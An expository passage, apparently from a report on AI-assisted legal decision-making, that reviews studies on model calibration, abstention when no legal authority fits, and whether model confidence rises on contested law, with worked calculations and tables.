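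Some legal benchmarks use "confidence" in a different sense. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026), "knowledge confidence" is a model's ability to resist misleading passages, such as a version of an EU regulation with altered dates. This score doesn't measure whether the answers a model gives with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time.

### How bins and sample size change the ECE

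*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines expected calibration error (ECE) exactly, without bins, but real test sets have too few answers at each confidence level to apply that definition. Researchers therefore group answers into bins by confidence, and their choice of bins can greatly change the result.

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and states only three levels of confidence:

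| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 40 | 38 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |

With bins that are 0.1 wide, the answers at exactly 0.90 lie on a boundary. If the evaluator puts them in the upper bin, the lower bin has a gap of 0.10 and the upper one a gap of 0.133:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.133 = 0.12$$

If they go in the lower bin, that bin has an average confidence of 0.875 and an accuracy of 0.875. Its gap disappears, and only the 20 answers at 0.95 count:

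$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.04$$

The same answers therefore produce an ECE of 0.12 or 0.04, depending on which bin includes the boundary values, a detail few readers would think to check. Models often state round numbers, so many answers can fall on a boundary. On the LSAT questions, every confidence figure from Llama 3.1 70B was a multiple of 5%. Michael and colleagues' formula puts 0.90 in the lower bin, but their written description puts it in the upper one. This hardly matters for the Llama models, which were so overconfident that no grouping could hide it, but grouping could hide miscalibration in a model that is too cautious at some confidence levels and too confident at others.

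Small samples add a further error. Even a perfectly calibrated model won't be right exactly eight times in every ten answers at 0.8, and the ECE counts each chance deviation as miscalibration. For $n$ answers at confidence $p$ in one bin, the average size of the deviation is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

Even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy will differ from its confidence by chance. At a confidence of 0.8, the average gap is 0.10 for 10 answers, 0.03 for 100 and 0.01 for 1,000. If 86 answers are spread evenly over four bins near 0.8, such a model would have an ECE of about 0.07 on average. The LSAT figures of 0.32 and above are far too large to be chance. But the difference between 0.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash is no reason to prefer one over the other, since each got three questions wrong. Dahl and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this chance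 error from their figures, which makes their small values easier to trust.

Some bins contain too few predictions to measure accuracy reliably. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model estimated its chance of proving each of a set of open mathematical conjectures, then tried to prove them. Of the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, 42 had a stated probability between 0.50 and 0.59, eight were in the 0.80s and one was at 0.90. The model solved three of the eight, so its true success rate in that bin could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 69%. It failed on the one at 0.90, which a calibration chart displays as an accuracy of zero. A court would have the same problem if it tested a model on a few hundred past cases and only a handful had stated probabilities near the court's cut-off.

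### Models from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a calibration test of late-2026 models on legal questions, apart from a small pilot on choosing the right legal holding. Tests in other subjects give some idea of what to expect.

In the mathematics test, published in November 2026, the model's mean stated probability was 62%, but it solved 10% of the conjectures. Its AUROC was 0.71, so its stated probabilities still separated the conjectures it could solve from the others fairly well. Open conjectures are an extreme case, but the result shows that a recent model can be badly overconfident and still give probabilities that are useful for ranking problems.

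Newer models also differ in how much of the confidence scale they use. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100, while Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. Across models from six companies, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. When the researchers provisionally re-marked the answers, the share fell to about 50%. A dispute over the answer key can change this measure of overconfidence by more than 20 points, and legal answer keys are probably more open to dispute than most.

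Accuracy remains a poor guide to calibration, as it was in 2024. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) compared 15 leading models on 200 unpublished questions, some of which nobody could answer. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than a system that guesses at random and gives its chance of being right as its confidence.

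*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) has the broadest recent data. Cacioli asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence figure on up to 1,500 exam questions each. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 0.65. The exam includes law, but Cacioli sorted its subjects into six broad groups, none of which is law alone.

Cacioli also looked at why newer models score higher. A newer model can raise its AUROC by correcting its predecessor's confident errors or by being less confident about the errors that remain. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions that its predecessor had got wrong with high confidence, but its confidence on the rest was only about 3 points lower. It also made 32 new errors, with a mean confidence of 91%. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of its predecessor's confident errors, but its mean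 confidence on the rest was 81%, down from 89%. For a court, Gemma's improvement means fewer wrong decisions, but many of the remaining ones would probably still pass a high confidence cut-off. Claude's improvement leaves more errors and makes them slightly easier to catch, though at 81% confidence many would still get through.

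## Checking whether a model declines when no authority fits

Nearly all the legal questions in these calibration tests had a right answer, and in the multiple-choice tests it was always one of the options. In real cases, the available authorities may not settle the question. A claimant may rely on a rule that no court in the state has considered, or a search may miss the one regulation that governs the claim. A system that sorts cases then has to detect this and pass the case to a human. A model can score well on ordinary benchmarks without being able to do this, because those benchmarks never test for it.

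Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer or answers that none of the options is right. They differ in how they treat hedged answers. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), a reply that the context is limited but the answer is probably no counts as an attempt to answer. That seems the right rule for a court, since a user can act on a hedged conclusion as easily as on a firm one.

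Models rarely abstain, at least on Islamic law. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) reports that the leading models were right 65–68% of the time and abstained on fewer than 4% of questions. Several models never abstained.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers encourage guessing by the way they score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected scores are:

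$$\text{guess: } p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

$$\text{abstain: } 0$$

Guessing has a higher expected score than declining whenever $p$, the chance of being right, is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave an answer with factual errors.

They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer and stating this in the question, so that guessing raises the expected score only when $p$ is above $t$. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in the test described earlier, in which models almost never declined.

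*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The last column below is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the score when each error subtracts one point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
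|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Although o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini had led only because it guessed more.

The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four stronger models, having each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

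The models remained overconfident even when the question stated the penalty. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The calculation shows what a benchmark rewards, but not how much of a model's guessing comes from that reward. Kalai and colleagues trace some of the guessing to an earlier stage, when a model first learns to predict text. For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, they prove that a model at this stage will make things up at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. A minor district court ruling that nobody has cited may well appear only once.

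### Removing the right holding

M. Mikail Demir applied this idea to legal authority in *Commit or Abstain?*, published in October 2026. The test uses CaseHOLD, a set of questions made from American court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a short statement of what the cited case held. CaseHOLD removes that statement, and the model must pick it from five options. The other four are similarly worded holdings from other citations.

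Demir added a sixth option to all 5,314 questions, stating that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another question, so that "none" became the correct answer. The replacements were about as similar to the missing holdings as CaseHOLD's own wrong options are, so they shouldn't have been unusually easy or hard to reject.

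In one question, a court declines to create a remedy that looks fairer to the appellant in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*. The replacement holding is also about remedies, but it concerns claims and remedies that a party pursued too late. All six generative models chose the replacement, while three of the four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, correctly answered "none".

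The first four rows of the table are the decision models. The last column, calculated from Demir's other figures, gives the share of all 5,314 questions on which the model chose a wrong holding.

| Model | Accuracy, original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right | Wrong holding, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18.1% |
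| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | 25.7% |
| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | 19.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36.0% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | 37.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48.5% |

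Accuracy on the original test is a poor guide to abstention. Gemini and pplx-decider both scored 88%, but when the right holding was removed, pplx-decider picked a wrong one far more often than Gemini did. Jev was ten points less accurate than either but picked a wrong one least often.

However, Jev's caution also led it to choose "none" on more than a quarter of the questions that had a right holding, about 955 needless abstentions compared with Gemini's 153. Over the whole test, the two models chose a wrong holding about equally often, because Jev did so more often than Gemini when the right holding was available.

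The comparison therefore depends on how often no authority fits, which Demir set at 31%. If each model's error rates on questions with and without a fitting authority stayed the same, Jev would choose fewer wrong holdings than Gemini only if more than about a quarter of questions lacked one. In a court where the share is lower, Gemini would choose fewer wrong holdings and abstain needlessly far less often.

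A model can also get a low rate of wrong picks by answering "none" too often. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, picked a holding on only 21.8% of the questions without a right one, a lower rate than any model in the table, but it also answered "none" to 58.1% of the questions that had a right holding.

Users of a decision model can choose how cautious it is by setting a cut-off on the probability of "none". By default, pplx-decider recognised only 43.5% of the questions without a correct holding, but its probabilities separated questions with and without one better than those of any other decision model, with an AUROC of 0.887. Lowering the cut-off raised the share it recognised to 57.7% and needless abstentions from 1.8% to 4.2%. Gemini recognised 62.2% at the same rate of needless abstention.

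Two models can be similarly calibrated but differ in how cautious they are. Demir trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to reproduce Jev's probabilities and another on the right answers, each with 10,000 questions. Their ECEs were almost the same, at 0.025 and 0.023, but the copy trained on Jev's probabilities abstained on 24.6% of the questions that had a right holding, compared with 7.2% for the other copy. Each training run took about 90 minutes on one graphics card, so a court that can't send files to an outside company could afford to train its own model.

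### How confident the wrong picks were

In the main test, Demir asked the generative models only for an answer. In a pilot on 1,000 of the questions, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna for its confidence. The model picked a holding on 60% of the questions that had no right holding, and its mean stated confidence in these wrong picks was 0.91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

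The stated confidence still contained some information. When Demir treated every answer below 0.90 as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the level achieved when a decision model vetoed doubtful answers. The pilot doesn't report how many right answers this cut-off would have rejected. A court would need labelled cases to find such a cut-off. Because this one is so close to the average confidence of the wrong picks, it could easily stop working if the model's confidence figures shifted by a few points.

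### The cost of requiring agreement

Accepting Gemini's answer only when another model agrees, as described earlier, trades wrong citations for needless reviews. With pplx-decider as the second model, the results per 1,000 questions are:

| | Wrong citations | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 184 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, if pplx-decider agrees | 94 | 127 |

A review is needless if the right holding was among the options. Suppose that one wrong citation costs as much as $k$ needless reviews. Requiring agreement is then cheaper when

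$$94k + 127 < 184k + 30, \quad\text{so}\quad k > \frac{97}{90} \approx 1.08$$

Declining is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary look-up. Few lawyers would dispute that it is, since courts fine people for wrong citations.

This calculation leaves out reviews of questions that had no right holding, which also take staff time. Gemini alone correctly flags about 195 of these per 1,000 questions, which brings the total a person already reviews to about 225. Requiring agreement adds the 97 needless reviews and up to 90 others, because a question without a right holding goes to a person whenever the check stops a wrong citation on it. Counting all 187 extra reviews, the check is still worthwhile once $k$ is above about 2.1. But staff might have to review roughly 410 of every 1,000 questions, and an agency with a backlog may not have enough staff to do so.

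The best arrangement changes as wrong citations become more harmful. At $k = 1$, the decision model d1-ultra alone does almost as well as any combination. At $k = 5$, for every pair Demir tested, some combination of the two models was best. At $k = 10$, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person and let through wrong citations on about 2% or fewer. Demir knows of no study that has measured $k$ for legal research, so these values are only illustrative.

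### Other models and other kinds of absence

Most of the generative models in the test are their developers' cheaper versions, and Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning settings. Stronger models with more time to reason might recognise a missing holding more often.

Older evidence gives some reason to doubt that more reasoning would help. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with a false premise or a missing fact. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then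 gave a definite answer.

The models did badly even though Kirichenko and colleagues leniently counted caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention. Instructions describing when to decline helped somewhat. But the tested models, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the legal test with the strongest current models.

The CaseHOLD test also covers only one artificial kind of absence, in which a holding from an unrelated case replaces the right one. In practice, a relevant case may have been overruled or may come from the wrong jurisdiction. These absences are probably harder to notice, because the authority is real and on point, and nothing in its wording shows that it does not apply.

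*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of missing authority, using South Korean fire-safety rules. One rule classes a floor as "windowless" if its openings make up no more than 1/30 of the floor area, but another decree defines floor area. A model given both texts should answer that the area is measured to the centrelines of the walls, while one given only the first should choose "cannot be answered". The researchers had GPT-4o write such questions, kept 3,395 after checks, and found that models adapted to the subject were more likely to invent an answer when the second text was missing.

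That result is awkward for an agency that plans to train a model on its own rules, but it may partly reflect the scoring. A model that correctly gives the definition from its training gets no credit, because the test requires it to rely on the texts provided. This is arguably the right standard for a court, since the definition from training may be out of date.

### When an "unknown" option causes abstention

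*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that offering models the option to abstain can make them decline questions they are able to answer. Three models answered 1,000 true-or-false logic questions, first with two options and then with "unknown" as a third. Every question had a definite answer, but the models chose "unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average.

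When the researchers replaced the option "unknown" with "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The researchers then repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, this time without the third option. The models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so they could probably answer about a third of these questions without guessing. Still, their abstentions weren't random, since on a separate set of questions to which "unknown" was the right answer, they chose it 85.1% of the time.

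On multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "unknown" lowered scores by only 1.2 points. CaseHOLD is closer to this format, so the extra option probably had little effect on the generative models there. Ling and colleagues did not test decision models, so the extra option could still have caused some of Jev's needless abstentions.

A benefits decision is closer to a true-or-false question. If an agency lets a model answer "eligible", "not eligible" or "cannot decide", the model may choose "cannot decide" for many claims it would otherwise have decided correctly. The effect was weaker in larger models, and it may be smaller on legal claims than on logic puzzles. An agency can measure it by running the same past cases with and without the third option and counting how many correct decisions become abstentions.

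## Checking whether uncertainty rises with legal difficulty

A careful reader can notice when no listed authority fits a case. Contested law is harder to recognise because there are authorities on both sides, and a model can write a fluent decision for either. A court that sorts cases by confidence therefore needs the model to be less confident in contested cases than in settled ones. Few researchers have tested whether models meet this requirement on legal questions. Of the legal calibration tests described earlier, only the Indian one included unsettled law, and only in a single scenario.

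### Four combinations

A model can be sure or unsure, and the law can be settled or contested. The table gives an invented unemployment claim for each combination, with 0.9 as the cut-off between sure and unsure.

| | Settled law | Contested law |
|---|---|---|
| Model is sure (0.97) | The claimant filed a year late with no excuse. The system rejects the claim, as any judge would. | The claimant quit over a pay cut on which adjudicators would split. The system decides, and no judge sees the claim. |
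| Model is unsure (0.60) | The claimant filed on the last permitted day, but the model lacks the deadline. A judge does a clerk's work. | Adjudicators would split over the pay cut. A judge decides. |

If a system sends claims to a judge only when the model's confidence is low, it fails when confidence is high on a claim where the law is contested, because no judge sees that claim. Low confidence where the law is settled only wastes judges' effort. An agency will notice the wasted effort because its judges will complain, but it may never notice the contested claims that the system decided, since those decisions look like all the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are contested and the system escalates the 200 with the lowest confidence. If confidence is unrelated to legal difficulty, about 20 of the contested claims reach a judge and the system decides the other 80.

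*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses its title phrase for cases where a model gives a contested legal term one meaning and hides the other plausible readings. One of its examples is Judge Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". The paper points out that this assumes there is one correct answer.

In one controlled experiment, a model answered consistently where judges were divided. In earlier research, 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal by a man convicted of aiding war crimes. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o nearly the same materials, with summaries in place of the longest documents, and ran each of four versions of the case 25 times. In one version, the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40% of the judges did. If confidence were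 measured by agreement between runs, the model's confidence would have been 1.0.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and on average only about eight judges saw each version. The judges also seem to have responded to sympathy for the defendant, which Posner and Saran treat as legally irrelevant. If so, some of the judges' disagreement had little to do with the law.

### Stand-ins for legal difficulty

There is no register of contested legal questions, so researchers use things they can count. Dissents are the most common choice because courts publish them, but a small panel is a poor sample of judges. Suppose that 60% of the judges who might have heard a case favour the claimant, and that three of them vote independently. The chance that they all agree is

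$$0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28$$

More than a quarter of these closely contested cases would produce no dissent. A panel of three would split 27% of the time even on a question where 90% of judges agree.

Real judges don't vote independently either. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) describes a "dissent aversion" that leads some judges to join a majority they disagree with. It also reports fewer dissents in federal courts of appeals with heavier caseloads, so a low dissent rate can reflect a heavy caseload rather than certainty about the law.

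A reversal shows that two courts reached different answers, but it is an imperfect measure of legal difficulty, because appeal courts also reverse plain mistakes and many people who lose a hard case can't afford to appeal. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) warns against treating outcomes as fixed truths, because they can depend on appeals, settlements and procedural decisions. A judgment also doesn't prove that the losing side's answer was wrong. If a court of seven votes 4–3, one judge could have changed the result, yet a test set usually records it in the same way as a 7–0 vote.

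Disagreement among experts who read the same file is the most direct measure of legal difficulty, since researchers can ask as many experts as they can pay. But the war-crimes experiment shows that experts can disagree for reasons other than the law.

Predictability is a newer proxy for legal difficulty. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi et al., 2026) used 102,721 American civil cases and estimated, at each filing, the chance that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It measured difficulty by the entropy of those three probabilities. The forecasts were right 61% of the time overall, and 95–97% of the time when the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, which it did for about one document in twenty.

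Extra information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved the forecasts for easier cases but not for the hardest ones. Lera and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the law itself was open in the hardest cases, because the forecasts may have lacked information that the parties knew but never filed. A predictable outcome doesn't show that the law is settled either, since a court that always sides with employers is easy to predict even if half the profession thinks it is wrong.

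### Predicting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights

Much of the research on predicting judgments uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Committees of three judges take cases covered by well-established case law, and chambers of seven take most of the others. A Grand Chamber of 17 hears some cases on referral. In one common form of the task, a program receives a description of the facts and the articles that the applicant says the state violated, and predicts which violations the court found.

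The flaw is that the court writes the description. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* notes that the court's registry usually produces the documents and that this influences their wording. Lera and colleagues make the same criticism of legal prediction in general, because nobody has the court's findings of fact until it has decided.

Whoever writes up the facts may leave out details that turned out not to matter and describe the rest in words that fit the result. A model can then infer the result from the wording, which raises its confidence above what the parties' own filings would justify. This probably distorts contested cases most, because the writer is most likely to shorten the losing side's version of events.

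### The split-vote study

*Through the Lens of Split Vote*, published in 2024, compared a model's probabilities with the judges' votes. The researchers extracted the votes for about 11,000 of the court's cases. An applicant can allege several violations, so these cases produced 17,604 separate decisions. The judges split on about 7% of them. In roughly 60% of the split chamber votes, one judge disagreed with the other six.

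The model was LegalBERT, a small classifier trained on legal text and far weaker than current language models. To compare it with the judges, the researchers used a measure called DistCE. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$\mathrm{DistCE} = |p - v|$$

where $p$ is the model's probability of a violation and $v$ is the share of judges who voted for one. If the model returns 0.95 and the judges vote 6–1 for a violation, the distance is 0.09. If they vote 4–3, it is 0.38.

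| | Unanimous votes | Split votes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | 69.3 | 53.7 |
| ECE | 0.233 | 0.299 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| Distance from the votes | 0.251 | 0.410 |
| Distance after temperature scaling | 0.372 | 0.283 |

The model was worse at predicting split decisions than unanimous ones. To measure how much the facts helped, the study compared the probability the model gave the actual result with the probability from a copy that had seen no facts. The facts improved predictions on unanimous votes (0.77) but made them slightly worse on split ones (−0.12). Among split votes, this measure had almost no relation to how deeply the judges disagreed (a correlation of −0.07, which could easily be chance). A court also couldn't use the measure on a pending case, because calculating it requires the result.

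Temperature scaling improved one kind of calibration while worsening the other. Across all cases, it cut the ECE from 0.238 to 0.030 but raised the average distance from the judges' votes from 0.26 to 0.37. For a unanimous vote, this distance is one minus the probability the model gave the actual result, and in those cases that probability fell from 0.75 to 0.63 on average.

The distance did fall on split votes, from 0.41 to 0.28, but the researchers don't count this as an improvement. They suspect that the correction, which divided the model's scores by 5.5, merely pushed most probabilities towards 0.5. A rough calculation supports this suspicion. If 60% of split votes are 6–1 and the rest are evenly divided between 5–2 and 4–3, a model that always answered 0.5 would have a distance of about 0.27.

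The researchers also trained a version on vote shares, so that a 4–3 decision counted as 0.57 instead of 1. It made fewer extremely confident predictions when judges disagreed, but its average distance on split votes hardly changed (0.407). This doesn't rule out the approach, because there were few split votes to learn from and only 112 in the test set.

The researchers found that judges disagreed slightly less on the court's most important cases, which it lists as key cases, than on others. Legal experts suggested that the court chooses key cases after deciding them and prefers ones on which the judges agreed, so an agency shouldn't use a case's importance to measure its difficulty.

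### Five hundred split appeals

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same answer each time to hard questions. The questions came from 500 federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that the models were less likely to recognise the case. Three models then answered which party should win, 20 times per question, with randomness switched off.

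| Model | Gave both answers at least once | Agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% of questions | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% of questions | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% of questions | 46.4% |

Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions. Measured by sampling agreement, its confidence on those 447 was 1.0, even though the questions had divided appeal judges and Claude sided with the court about half the time. In practice, an agency would turn on randomness before measuring sampling agreement, which would probably lower the measured confidence.

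The paper treats Claude and GPT-4o as slightly better than chance and Gemini as worse, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. That margin is calculated as if all 10,000 answers from each model were independent, but they are 20 nearly identical answers to each of 500 questions. With 500 questions, the margin is closer to four points, and none of the three figures is clearly different from 50%. A low figure here isn't evidence of poor legal reasoning, since the dissenting judges would have scored zero.

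A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction was broader than necessary, and the models' answers differed on that point.

### What instability measures

With randomness switched off, changes in a model's answer may come from small differences in how the provider's computers round and add numbers. These differences can change the answer only if two possible next words are almost tied. Sometimes the tie is about the law, but in a long analysis it could just as well be about how to begin a paragraph, and the opening may then steer the conclusion, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean the case is hard.

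If legal difficulty were the main cause of instability, different models should be unstable on the same questions. The overlap was small, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.18 between the models' stability. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected if their instability were unrelated. However, every question in the set was hard, and this narrower range of difficulty may have weakened the correlations.

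There is no comparison set of unanimous appeals condensed in the same way. If Claude changed its answer on 2% of those and 10.6% of the split ones, these changes would help identify contested cases, but if the rate were about 10% for both, they would mainly reflect chance.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) made a similar comparison outside law, testing whether models that judge safety change their verdicts after rewording that should make no difference. GPT-5.4-mini changed 2.7% of its verdicts on clear items and 3.8% on ambiguous ones, while Gemini Flash changed 21.5% and 25.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdicts slightly more often on the clear items. How often verdicts changed depended far more on the model than on whether the item was clear or ambiguous.

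In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models that graded other models' answers reversed themselves 2.9% of the time on easy questions and 23.6% on hard ones. This gap follows from the paper's definition of a hard question, which is one on which the graders reversed themselves at least 10% of the time. A legal study would make the same mistake if it chose its hard cases by how often the model reversed itself.

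### Models as judges in 2026

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 model configurations as judges on 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Given the facts and the legal question but no arguments, each configuration gave its usual answer in 71–97% of runs. Most of the stronger configurations did so in at least 89% of runs, even though appeal judges had disagreed about every case.

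When the models also read an argument for each side, reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11–58% of trials. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree about 3–6% of the time. Reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts, clearly more than run-to-run variation would explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs would disagree 8–15% of the time. Reversing the order changed 11% of its verdicts, which could be chance.

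An agency can swap the order of the arguments as an easy extra check on a model that otherwise gives the same answer every time. The check still needs testing on settled cases, because if the order also changes the model's answers there, the agency would send judges files that don't need their review.

Agreement between different models is no better a sign that the law is settled. In the study of 500 appeals, pairs of models agreed with each other 70–79% of the time, far more often than they agreed with the court. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also reports much more disagreement among humans than among models.

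*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from the Thai bar examination, where some essay answers fell into a gap in the marking regulation. On three contested marks, one examiner took a strict view and two took a generous one, while three models all chose a mark in between. Anyone who saw only the models' marks would have concluded that the regulation was clear.

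### Confidence and human disagreement

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence from law. Three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether it follows the text of a statute or its purpose. They could also answer "unknown/hard to say". All ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, chose that option more often when the annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and most often when all three differed.

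This is encouraging, but the questions were about how to classify an opinion, not who should win. The option also covers opinions that never address the point, so a model that chooses it may be answering correctly rather than expressing doubt. The models gave no confidence figures.

Zheng and colleagues also asked the models to decide the 110 cases behind those opinions, each with one dissent. The models' answers matched the court's in 91% of cases on average, which the researchers attributed mostly to recall. Always giving the more common answer would have matched in 57%. High confidence is justified when a model recalls the result, however close the vote was, so famous old cases can't show whether its confidence falls when the law is contested.

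Two studies outside law directly compared models' confidence with human disagreement, and their results conflict. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small models marked exam answers and stated their confidence.

| Model | Mean confidence, human markers agreed | Mean confidence, human markers split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| GPT Nano | 0.824 | 0.769 |
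| Gemini Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 |

All three models were less confident when the human markers disagreed. If the confidence scores followed a bell curve, the gaps between agreed and disputed answers would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.79 for Claude Haiku, 0.69 for GPT Nano and 0.65 for Gemini Lite. But Gemini Lite's average confidence on the disputed answers was still 0.98, so most of those answers would pass any ordinary cut-off.

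*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) studied the moderation of online comments with a decision model. The model's confidence had no relation to disagreement among human raters (AUROC 0.46), and it was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments that divided them. A simple statistical classifier predicted disagreement better (0.70). Splitting the question into small parts and measuring how widely the model's answers to them varied worked best (0.75).

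An agency could try the same with the Colorado pay-cut claim. It would ask separately about each factor the adjudicator must weigh, then check whether the answers favor different outcomes. It is unknown whether this would identify the claims on which adjudicators disagree, since offensive comments and benefit claims have little in common.

### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would have to separate contested law from missing knowledge as causes of a model's uncertainty. The case files should contain what the parties submitted, without the court's own account of the facts. The cases should have been decided after the model's training ended, so that it can't recall the results. Stillwell and Harrington (2026) show in *Predicting the Court* that this is practical, at least for forecasting. They had four leading models predict every case argued in the Supreme Court's term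 that began in October 2025.

Seven adjudicators would then decide each file independently, without knowing the result. They would also mark files that lack a necessary fact, and the researchers would analyse those separately. A file would count as contested if at least two of the seven disagreed with the rest. Under this rule, the panel would identify about 82% of questions on which the profession divides 60–40 and wrongly include about 15% of those on which the profession divides 90–10. With a panel of three and a rule that one dissent is enough, the figures would be 72% and 27%.

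The model would decide every file twice, once from memory and once with the relevant statutes and cases in the prompt. The invented confidence figures below show why both runs are needed.

| | Settled, from memory | Settled, with the law | Contested, from memory | Contested, with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence follows legal difficulty | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Confidence follows only the model's knowledge | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

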